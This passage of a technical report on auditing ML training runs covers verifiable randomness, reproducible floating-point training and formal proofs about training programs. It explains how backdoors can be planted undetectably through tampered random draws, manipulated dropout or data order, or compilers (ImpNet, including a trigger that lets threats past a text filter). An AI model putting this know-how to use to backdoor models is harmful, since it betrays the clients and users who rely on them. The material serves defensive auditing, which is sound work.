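Sometimes the trainer can't give the auditor the seed. In differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to hide individual records, anyone who knows the seed can calculate the noise and subtract it. A verifiable random function lets the auditor check individual draws without learning the others.

The trainer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, such as a step number, the secret key gives one output and a short proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm the output is correct. To anyone without the secret key, outputs the trainer hasn't revealed look random. The trainer can't produce a second valid output for the same input, whereas with an ordinary signature it could sign any number it chose.

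The trainer could still try many keys and keep a convenient one. To prevent this, it must publish its public key before the client reveals $r_C$, and the input must include the joint seed as well as the step. The joint seed can be public, since nobody can calculate the draws from it without the secret key. Producing a proof for each of billions of draws would be far too slow, so the program calculates one output per step and uses it as the key for a fast generator. In a common standard, each proof takes 80 bytes, so the proofs for the company's 50,000 steps take 4 megabytes.

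The photo company probably doesn't need this. If its run adds no privacy noise, the trainer can give the seed to the auditor, and the plain protocol is easier to implement correctly.

### A backdoor in the random draws alone

Goldwasser and colleagues give the strongest reason to check where random numbers come from. In their construction, the trainer runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random draws. The finished model has a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the draws.

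The model is a simple two-way classifier based on random Fourier features. For an input $x$, it calculates

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. Each term $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $g_i$ and $x$.

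The attacker picks a secret key $k$, a small change to the input, and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum and the model's answer therefore change sign too. Because this works whatever the weights are, the attacker doesn't have to interfere with training.

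To anyone without the key, the vectors look like ordinary normally distributed ones. The proof relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, in which $y$ is a normally distributed vector and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either $z$ is uniformly random or it follows a hidden rule,

$$z = \gamma \langle y, v\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

where $v$ is a secret direction, $e$ is a little noise and $\gamma$ is a scale that must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for vectors with $d$ entries. The assumption is that no algorithm can tell the two cases apart in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Earlier work had shown that doing so would be as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Any efficient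 detector for the backdoor would therefore also solve a problem that cryptographers have long failed to solve.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive in a network that goes on to train its random starting weights, as the photo company's does. They built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Its proof relies on an assumption about how hard it is to find a hidden pattern in noisy data, rather than one about lattices.

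### The lattice results of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than expected, which raises the question of whether it could also detect this backdoor. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices, which cryptographers use because they are more efficient, and that its advantage appears only at extremely large sizes. CLWE rests on arbitrary lattices, which lack this structure.

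CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic says it found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind those systems. Aaronson concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but both problems are based on structured lattices.

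Another late-2026 paper, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), derives a slightly faster attack and extends it to unstructured problems and general lattice reduction. ChatGPT wrote the text at Smart's prompting. The attack depends on a theorem from other recent preprints, takes longer than polynomial time, and has no practical advantage at any realistic size, so the assumption behind the undetectable backdoor still stands. If the assumption failed, the client would benefit, because it might become possible to test for this particular backdoor.

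The auditor can detect tampered vectors by regenerating each $g_i$ from the joint seed and checking whether it matches. This works even though the proof shows that nobody can recognise the tampered vectors by examining them. The attacker's vectors won't match, because they were built around a key. The attacker also has no realistic chance of finding a seed that happens to produce suitable vectors. For a key chosen in advance, an honest vector has roughly a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of the required value, so the probability that 1,000 vectors all do is about $10^{-1000}$.

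## Making a training run repeatable

Once the seed fixes every random draw, two runs that follow the same specification should differ only because of rounding. Those differences start in the last digits but grow during training, and an auditor who compares hashes needs every digit to match.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000 this leaves a gap of 8 between neighbouring numbers, so 100,000,001 does not exist in the format and rounds to 100,000,000. The result of a short sum then depends on which two numbers the computer combines first:

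$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Training consists largely of long sums. A machine gets the same result every time it adds the same numbers in the same order, but several things change that order.

In a parallel reduction, a GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial results. GPU models have different numbers of cores (10,752 in NVIDIA's A40 and 3,840 in its Titan XP), so they divide the same sum differently. Two GPU models can therefore produce different results even if each produces exactly the same result every time.

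Atomic additions cause variation even on a single GPU. Each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so small delays change the order of the additions. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Software also picks among several kernels, which are implementations of the same operation. It sometimes picks by timing them, so two runs on the same GPU can use different kernels.

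When several GPUs train a model together, each computes part of a sum and a communication library combines the parts. The library chooses its method based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. Moving a run from two GPUs to four can therefore change the result even if all the GPUs are identical.

Chips from different makers can give different results even when the order is the same. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, some hardware computes $a \times b + c$ in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. With rounding to three significant digits, $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ gives 0.0001 the first way and 0 the second. Second, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

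Even the random draws may not match across GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found that one PyTorch function gave identical numbers on five GPU types for up to 40,960 draws, but at 40,961, an older GPU gave different numbers from the rest. The photo company's dropout layer needs 409,600 draws per batch, so its draws could differ between GPUs even if both parties are honest and use the right seed.

Threads that share a generator cause a similar problem on one machine, because whichever thread draws first gets the next number. In *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues describe two runs with the same seed that both reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary images, but 28% and 48% on images altered to mislead the model. Giving each draw a fixed address, as in the seed protocol above, removes both problems.

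### How a small difference grows

The weights at one step determine the gradient at the next, so a rounding error feeds back into training. For plain gradient descent, a small difference $\delta_t$ between the weights of two runs develops roughly as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and $\epsilon_t$ is the new rounding error. Where the loss curves upwards, training usually shrinks the difference. Where it curves downwards, the difference grows at every step. If it grew by a factor of 1.001 per step, a difference of $10^{-7}$ would reach 0.1 after about 14,000 steps, well within the company's 50,000.

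An accidental software bug at ByteDance shows how a tiny error can spread. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs in which two threads interfered with each other at step 3,080 and corrupted a few values on one GPU. One step later, the training loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. By the time the loss visibly diverged, most of the GPUs held wrong values. Engineers spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause.

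Rounding has a small effect on the weights as a whole compared with other sources of variation. Srivastava and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.1 between the weights of models trained on different GPU types, against 133.2 between models trained with different data orders. The distances between the models' outputs were 0.26 and 5.3, respectively. But averages can hide large effects on particular inputs, such as the swings in accuracy on single classes that Pham and colleagues found even with every seed fixed.

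Low-precision formats increase this sensitivity. Rhyner and colleagues divided a language model with 8 billion weights among four GPUs instead of two. This changed 18 times as many word predictions with MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as with BF16, a common 16-bit format.

### Repeating a run on the same type of GPU

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* notes that fixing the seeds is the first and easiest remedy. However, fixed seeds are not enough to resume a run from a checkpoint. Resuming also requires a record of how many numbers each generator has produced and how the program has shuffled the data so far.

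Xu and colleagues built a tool, DETrain, that saves the states of the random number generators and recreates the shuffles by rerunning the training loop without the compute-heavy gradient calculations. It also gives each training example its own generator and turns on the framework's deterministic kernels. They trained each of 29 models twice from the start and resumed it from four checkpoints, and the weights matched exactly every time. On average, training took about 15% longer in PyTorch and 46% longer in TensorFlow. PyTorch checkpoints grew by only about 10 kilobytes, but some TensorFlow checkpoints grew by as much as a gigabyte, partly because TensorFlow creates a separate generator for every random operation.

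Deterministic kernels replace atomic additions with sums in a fixed order. Using them requires settings in several libraries. For one combination of tools, vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells users to turn on deterministic modes in two programs, fix the communication method and the matrix library's working memory, and uninstall FlashAttention-3, a fast attention library. A client that declares only "deterministic mode" could easily miss one of these steps.

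FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode, but according to *DASH* (2026) it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. Much of the loss comes from threads waiting for their turn to add. Better scheduling made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster. By contrast, Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for the deterministic version of NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a framework for training large language models.

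If the photo company's network fits on one GPU, this is probably the best option. The specification can name the GPU model, the software versions and every deterministic setting, and the auditor can rent a GPU of that model. But the client can use only auditors who have access to that hardware.

### One order on every machine

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, makes different GPUs add in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, explain the method with matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a separate sum:

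$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

The GPU can calculate the entries in any order, or all at once, without changing their values. Only the additions within each entry have to follow a fixed order. RepOps therefore calculates the entries in parallel and adds the terms of each one in sequence.

For large matrices, this took about 35% longer than PyTorch's usual method on one GPU and 60–70% longer on another. The slowdown is greater for small matrices because they offer less parallel work. Training a Llama language model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older T4. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, took 312% longer on the A100 and 258% longer on the T4. This version of RepOps handled only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time.

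Donaghy and colleagues later extended it to a full pretraining run. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs for almost 28 days. The data order depends on the seed, not on the number of GPUs. The program adds gradients in a fixed order on each GPU, then across the eight GPUs in a machine, then across machines. An auditor can repeat the same additions one after another on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple GPU or ordinary processor.

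This demonstration is much larger than any before it, but the run was 5.2 times slower than optimised PyTorch on six machines and 6.8 times slower on one. It would have been slower still without 8-bit integer arithmetic, since the repeatable kernels were 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine in 16-bit arithmetic. The earlier RepOps tests probably showed much smaller overheads because they used 32-bit arithmetic on both sides of the comparison, and ordinary 16-bit training makes better use of the GPU's fast matrix hardware. The 8-bit version also ended with a loss about 0.2 higher than a 16-bit PyTorch run with the same data and settings.

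The evidence for exact repetition is partly indirect. The run restarted from checkpoints several times, and the team used hashes of the repeated steps to validate the restarts. But Rhyner and colleagues point out that the paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. RepOps is also proprietary. As with random number generators, a second implementation would be a better check than the trainer's copy.

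Rhyner and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed order by making the sums exact. In MXFP4, a program can write the numbers in a sum as whole multiples of a common unit, with integers $a_k$ and $b_k$. If

$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

then every partial sum is a whole number small enough for the 32-bit format to hold exactly. Nothing gets rounded, so every order gives the same answer. In the earlier example, replacing 100,000,000 with 1,000,000 satisfies this condition, and both orders give 1.

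At most 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix results in the paper's test. CertiSum checks the condition with little computation as it runs and uses a slower exact method when the check fails. It always uses the slower method for attention and for nearly all weight gradients. Over 200 training steps, an 8-billion-weight model stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and on different arrangements of the AMD GPUs. Training took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training at the larger input sizes tested. That is a far smaller slowdown than Open-1B's, though 200 steps is a short test and the method relies on the small number of digits in a 4-bit format.

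### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order and then remove the resulting differences. Both parties calculate in 64 bits and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually gives both parties the same number.

Rounding alone fails when a result falls close to the midpoint between two permitted values. Suppose the parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer calculates 2.5000001 and the auditor calculates 2.4999999, the trainer gets 3 and the auditor gets 2. A network produces so many values that this happens at almost every step, and the runs then diverge. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

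Copying every choice would create new errors. If the trainer calculates 2.0000001, it rounds down to 2. An auditor with 1.9999999 would correctly round up to 2, but an instruction to round down would produce 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if

$$|x - \text{round}(x)| > \tau$$

and otherwise tells the auditor to round normally. The threshold $\tau$ has to be large enough to cover the disagreement between GPUs, but less than half the gap between permitted values, or the log would miss the boundary cases. For convolution layers, the best threshold was about 0.305 of the gap. Normalisation layers involve shorter calculations on which the GPUs agree more closely, so the threshold could be 0.499.

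One test of the method trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10. Another fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. In both tests, the trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). Rounding without the log did not achieve this.

The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can predict which ones, so the trainer has to log them all. The compressed logs took 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. At the ResNet-50 rate, the photo company's run would produce 4.8 terabytes of logs. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits, removed the need for corrections in these tests without affecting accuracy, but a value could still land on a rounding boundary in a longer run.

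Rounding and logging made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. The slowdown compared with ordinary training is probably much larger. A ResNet-50 step on 64 small images took 24 seconds even without rounding or logging, which suggests that the baseline already used slow 64-bit arithmetic. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra bits, and that the method gives up the speed of low-precision training.

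A dishonest trainer could also choose which way to round. With $n$ values close to a rounding boundary, it can choose among $2^n$ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor, because rounding changes the model far less than the order of the data does, but they leave the question open. The auditor should at least refuse any correction to a value that is not close to a boundary. The correction rule published by Srivastava and colleagues does not check this, so a trainer could use false log entries to change many more values.

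The costs in the table come from different models and baselines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Hardware on which results matched | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved generator state and deterministic kernels (Xu and colleagues) | One GPU | 15% more time in PyTorch, 46% in TensorFlow |
| Fixed order on one GPU (Arun and colleagues) | Different NVIDIA GPUs | 67% to 374% more time for a 1-billion-weight model |
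| Fixed order across a cluster (Donaghy and colleagues) | Designed for NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| Exact 4-bit sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% more time at larger input sizes |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 1.2 to 1.7 times slower, plus 20 to 96 megabytes per step |

### Large language models

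Much of the recent work began with running models rather than training them. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab examined why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. Willison (2025) quotes its finding that models usually generate text without atomic additions. The main cause is that servers process users' requests in batches whose size keeps changing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how kernels split up their sums.

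Batch-invariant kernels divide sums the same way for every batch size. With them, an 8-billion-weight model gave identical output in 1,000 runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, soon cut that reduction to about 34%. Such kernels could also help an auditor whose GPU can hold only part of a training batch, because each example's output stays the same in a smaller batch. The auditor would still have to add the gradients in the trainer's order.

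By 2026, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had made its kernels for training and for generating text deterministic and batch-invariant, with what *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as minimal overhead. In the attention backward pass, for example, each of the GPU's processors adds into its own buffer instead of a shared total, and a final step combines the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek did this mainly to make debugging easier and keep training consistent with later use, so a trainer may have reasons to want repeatability even if no client asks for it.

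Training runs of mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V4, are harder to repeat. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference in the last bit can send the token to the other expert, which does a completely different calculation. Zhou and colleagues found one-bit errors in routing kernels that later made arrays the wrong size. GPUs also send tokens to the same expert at the same time, so the order of arrival varies. DeepSeek fixes the order beforehand and gives each sender a separate buffer.

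In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. One program usually generates the answers while another updates the weights, and the two use different kernels. Many methods weight each token by the ratio of its probabilities before and after an update. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that if the two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights, this ratio effectively compares two different models.

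Several groups have removed the disagreement between the two programs. vLLM (2025) demonstrated exact agreement on a model with 1.7 billion weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) sums partial results in a fixed tree, so the programs can divide a model among different numbers of GPUs and still agree. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) covers other ways of dividing the work, including by expert.

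Matching kernels don't make a run repeatable if sampling is asynchronous, meaning one program keeps generating answers while the other updates the weights. The speed of each machine then determines which version of the weights generated an answer and when the trainer used it. The trainer has to log both, as with the asynchronous threads described earlier. The auditor can then replay the updates in the recorded order and regenerate a sample of the answers to check that they came from the logged weights.

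Hardware faults can spoil any of these methods. A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Zhou and colleagues detected more than 21 cases at ByteDance with OpGuard, a tool that compares short fingerprints of the values in two runs. A corrupted step would look the same as tampering to an auditor. An honest trainer should therefore repeat some steps on other machines during the run and return to an earlier checkpoint if the results differ.

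### What is intrinsic and what is a choice

Finite-precision arithmetic has to round, but it can round the same way every time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, and the results from Open-1B, CertiSum and DeepSeek support that view for the arithmetic. The order of additions, the choice of kernels and the communication between machines are engineering choices that trainers usually leave open because this is faster.

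No specification can settle the timing of asynchronous work or the failure of a chip in advance. The trainer can, however, avoid asynchronous work or record its timing, and can look for faults by repeating steps. No part of ordinary training is therefore inherently impossible to repeat, though repeating it can take a lot of extra work, particularly if the auditor uses different hardware.

The client has to make the choice before training starts, because nobody can recover the order in which the threads added their numbers once a run with atomic additions has finished. The auditor can then only judge whether the remaining differences are small enough.

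## Proving properties of the training program

Program verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. A test covers only the inputs someone tried, code reviewers miss many faults, and replaying the training run repeats any flaw in the program.

### What a proof covers

Verifying a program requires a specification, which states in mathematical terms what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. People usually write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, where a small, heavily reviewed proof checker checks every step. People can therefore rely on the proof without understanding it, but someone still has to understand the specification.

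Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, give a small example. A programmer needs the derivative of $\log(1+e^x)$ and writes $1/(1+e^x)$. When the programmer tries to prove this correct, the proof assistant reduces the problem to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

This is false, and the right-hand side is the correct derivative. A test at $x=0$ would have missed the error, because both sides equal 0.5 there. At $x=2$, the program returns 0.12 instead of 0.88.

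Training programs also make random choices, and a specification can handle these in several ways. The simplest is to treat the seed as one more input, which makes the program an ordinary function of its data and seed.

A specification can also require a property to hold for every seed. For the photo company, a useful property is that each pass uses every photograph exactly once. A trainer then cannot find a seed that breaks the property, however many they try.

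Other requirements concern the distribution of results, such as dropout switching off each unit with probability 0.5. One seed gives one mask, so such a requirement only makes sense across many seeds. A proof about the distribution still allows rare bad outcomes, and a trainer who picks the seed can search for one that produces them.

### Random choices that ignore the data

A specification doesn't have to define a malicious dropout mask. It can instead limit what the program may use to choose the mask. No published proof of this kind for a training program seems to exist, so the following is a derivation. For a fixed dropout rate, the requirement is

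$$\text{mask}(s, t, l, n;\ x, y, \theta) = \text{mask}(s, t, l, n;\ x', y', \theta')$$

for every seed $s$, step $t$, layer $l$ and shape $n$, and for any two sets of photographs, labels and weights. In other words, changing the data or the weights must not change the mask. The order of the photographs should likewise depend only on the seed, the number of the pass $e$ and the size of the dataset $N$:

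$$\text{order}(s, e, N;\ D, \theta) = \text{order}(s, e, N;\ D', \theta')$$

Computer-security researchers call this property noninterference. They normally use it to protect secrets, requiring that a change in a secret input never change an output that outsiders can see. Here the photographs, labels and weights take the place of the secret input, and the masks and the order that of the visible output. In the seed protocol described earlier, different data would produce a different seed, but the requirement still makes sense because it compares runs with the same seed.

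An automatic tool can check noninterference by marking variables. It marks the photographs, labels and weights, then every value the program computes from a marked value. It also marks any variable the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a marked value, such as a branch that runs only for photographs labelled violent. If the mask is still unmarked at the end, the requirement holds.

All four dropout attacks of Yuan and colleagues fail this check, as does assigning the harshest honestly drawn masks to violent images. Sorting photographs by loss or searching for matched batches makes the training order fail for the same reason. If the requirement also covers augmentation draws, it rules out the AugMix backdoor, which searches for blending proportions that imitate a poisoned batch.

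Code written without malicious intent can also fail. If the generator produces random numbers in sequence and the augmentation routine draws an extra one for large photographs, every later mask depends on the sizes of earlier photographs. Giving each draw a fixed address removes this dependence.

Noninterference doesn't exclude a harmful choice that ignores the data, such as always switching off the same units. It also allows an attacker who already has the photographs to work out a harmful order in advance and store it in the code as a list. A stronger specification requires each draw to match the declared generator, so that unit $i$ is off exactly when

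$$F_s(\text{dropout}, l, t, i) < r$$

This property implies noninterference, because the data doesn't appear in the formula. However, establishing this property requires a proof about the generator and the code around it, whereas a tool can check noninterference in unfamiliar code without knowing which generator the code uses.

| Attack | Noninterference | Draws proved to match the generator |
|---|---|---|
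| The four dropout attacks | Excluded | Excluded |
| Honest masks reassigned to chosen photographs | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ordering by loss, or batches matched during the run | Excluded | Excluded |
| The same units always off | Allowed | Excluded |
| A harmful order stored in the code | Allowed | Excluded |
| A seed picked from many | Allowed | Allowed |
| A data file arranged to suit a known seed | Allowed | Allowed |
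| A second objective in the loss | Allowed | Allowed |
| Storage that returns the wrong photograph, or paused threads | Outside the proof | Outside the proof |

### Comparing two runs

Noninterference compares two runs of the same program, so a proof has to cover both. Cryptographers have tools for this, such as EasyCrypt, because many of their proofs show that an attacker can't tell two systems apart. Such a proof goes through the two programs side by side and pairs up their random draws.

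For dropout, the proof gives both runs the same seed. If their masks match for every seed, and the seed is uniformly random and independent of the data, then

$$P(m \mid x, y) = \frac{\text{number of seeds that give } m}{\text{number of seeds}} = P(m)$$

This is the condition that honest dropout has to satisfy. The proof therefore establishes a fact about probabilities without any statistical testing.

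Cryptographers also prove that replacing a generator with true randomness makes almost no difference. With a cryptographic generator, no efficient program can tell its output from truly random numbers. Training a model and testing whether it turned out badly is itself an efficient program, so

$$P(\text{bad model with the generator}) \le P(\text{bad model with true randomness}) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible. This holds only if nobody chose the code or data with the seed in view. It doesn't cover the Mersenne Twister or Philox, because neither is a cryptographic generator.

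The company can get part of the benefit of a proof from differential testing, which means comparing two runs that should agree. It runs its ordinary PyTorch script twice with the same seed, but with different photographs and shuffled labels the second time, and compares the masks and the order. These are whole numbers, so they should match exactly on the same machine.

This test would expose the min activation attack at the first step, but it could easily miss the blind neuron separation attack, which manipulates the masks only once in the run. A proof covers every step, including any at which dormant code would start to run.

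### What researchers have proved

In 2017, Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, a small machine-learning system with a proof that its gradients are correct on average. It handles computation graphs in which some steps are random. For a graph $g$ with weights $\theta$ and random values $X$, the main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(g, X)\big]$$

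The left side is the average gradient that the program computes, and the right side is the true gradient of the average loss. The theorem requires certain derivatives and integrals to exist, and the team wrote another program to prove that they do for particular models. The proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stored intermediate results for reuse.

The team used Certigrad to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on MNIST. Its encoder and decoder had two layers each. The loss fell as fast as in TensorFlow, and each pass took 7% longer on two processor cores. The proof adds no running time, because the proof assistant checks it once, during development.

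The theorem would not have stopped Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, which altered the loss, because Certigrad would compute the correct gradient of any cost function it was given, including one with a second objective.

Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, proved that gradient descent stops and reaches a point where the gradient is small. With a step size of $1/L$, their most general theorem bounds the number of steps by a multiple of

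$$\frac{L\,(f(x_0) - f(x^*))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $f(x_0)$ is the starting loss, $f(x^*)$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the gradient size at which the program stops. $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Networks with ReLU units generally have no such limit, because their gradient can jump. The theorem also assumes the exact gradient of the whole loss, so it doesn't cover random batches or dropout.

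The program is a loop of a few lines, but the three gradient-descent theorems took 1,085 lines of Isabelle code. Across all the methods in the paper, automatic tools finished 43 of the 62 proof tasks directly. Most of the effort went into the surrounding mathematics, which included another 4,754 lines of general calculus.

Proving a result can also reveal a condition that textbooks leave out. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, proved that Hopfield networks, an early type of network that stores patterns, settle into a stable state, and found that the order of updates has to be fair to all the units. They also proved that Boltzmann machines, which update their units at random, converge to a single probability distribution. The project took about 16,000 lines, and most of the Boltzmann part can't run as a program because it uses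 abstract real numbers.

The broadest system is TorchLean, which lets people define and train networks in Lean with commands similar to PyTorch's. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, gives the correct derivative for any graph built from operations whose derivative rules have been proved correct. A new network therefore needs no new proof if it uses only those operations.

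| Part of the program | Coverage in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Linear layers, convolutions, softmax and common losses | Derivative proof over the real numbers |
| ReLU, logarithm and square root | Derivative proof except at problem points, such as ReLU at zero |
| Dropout | Derivative proof for a mask that is already fixed |
| Drawing random numbers and other random masks | Not covered by the derivative proof |
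| Pooling layers, complete GPT and vision-transformer models | Not covered by the derivative proof |
| Translation of the user's program into a graph | Proof for a limited class of programs |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Exact model in Lean, with the match to real hardware assumed |
| GPU kernels | Testing or assumption |

The dropout row matters most here because the attacks of Yuan and colleagues change how the program picks its mask, and the theorem shows only that the gradient is correct once the program has one.

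TorchLean can run language models and image models, but George and colleagues checked properties of much smaller networks. One is a classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and about 650 adjustable values. For 318 of 360 test images, Lean confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 per input would alter the classifier's answer. In another example, one stage of building a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic.

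### From the proof to the machine

The main theorems about gradients assume real numbers with unlimited precision. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that replacing them with floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification. Bryant and colleagues leave rounding to later work. TorchLean includes proofs that connect its exact 32-bit model to a mathematical model of rounding, but someone still has to show that a particular GPU behaves the same way.

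The gap matters less for random choices. A shuffle reorders integers, and a program can choose a dropout mask by comparing random integers with a fixed threshold. A proof about these parts can therefore hold exactly on real hardware, even if the rest of the run involves rounding.

Python is a bigger obstacle because an imported package can overwrite another package's variables, as Gao and colleagues showed. A proof about the dropout function therefore doesn't rule out interference from the rest of the program. Libraries written in other languages also fall outside the proof. Certigrad relies on the unverified library Eigen for matrix calculations, and TorchLean treats GPU kernels as external components.

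The company could avoid much of this by moving the random choices into a separate process that receives only the seed, the settings and the shapes. If the process can't read the photographs, labels or weights, its output can depend on them only through the shapes. The proof then has to cover the isolation between processes rather than every Python package. Such proofs exist for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, although they don't cover every hardware side channel or the software that runs a GPU. The auditor would still have to check that the training process applied the masks it received.

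### Compilers that introduce backdoors

A compiler translates a program or model into code for a particular machine, so a compromised compiler can invalidate the client's earlier checks. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) altered TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, to add a backdoor while translating a finished model. The backdoor always worked when the trigger was present and never changed the answer for ordinary inputs. The training data, training program and weights stayed clean.

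The trigger is a hidden pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". In one example, this pattern made a content filter pass a threatening message. The text pattern doesn't appear in Wikipedia. In images, the pattern contains 300 bits of information, so each random pattern a tester tried would have about a one in $2^{300}$ chance of matching it. The attacker could supply a precompiled model, a modified copy of the compiler, or a new component for an existing compiler.

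Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor if the model has been tampered with, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. Compilers combine and reorder operations to save time, which slightly changes the rounding. For ordinary models, the largest differences in output were between about $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$. Chen and colleagues built models in which certain units stay off before compilation but turn on afterwards if the trigger is present. Later layers then amplify the difference.

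They tested six image models with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label for 96.6% to 100% of images. On clean images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. One version worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU but did nothing in the other five setups, so an auditor who used a different compiler would miss it.

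Chen and colleagues also tested the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and, in 31 of them, found input patterns that changed the prediction after compilation. The predictions were relatively easy to change because they started from images for which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, and the patterns were fairly large. Still, the original and compiled versions of a model can give different predictions for some inputs even if nobody has tampered with the model.

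The deliberate attack requires specially prepared weights. If the company has a sound specification and an exact replay produces the delivered weights, the trainer can't have added this backdoor after training. ImpNet can still compromise the model when the company compiles it for its website, and a malicious compiler could also alter the training program.

### Checking what the compiler did

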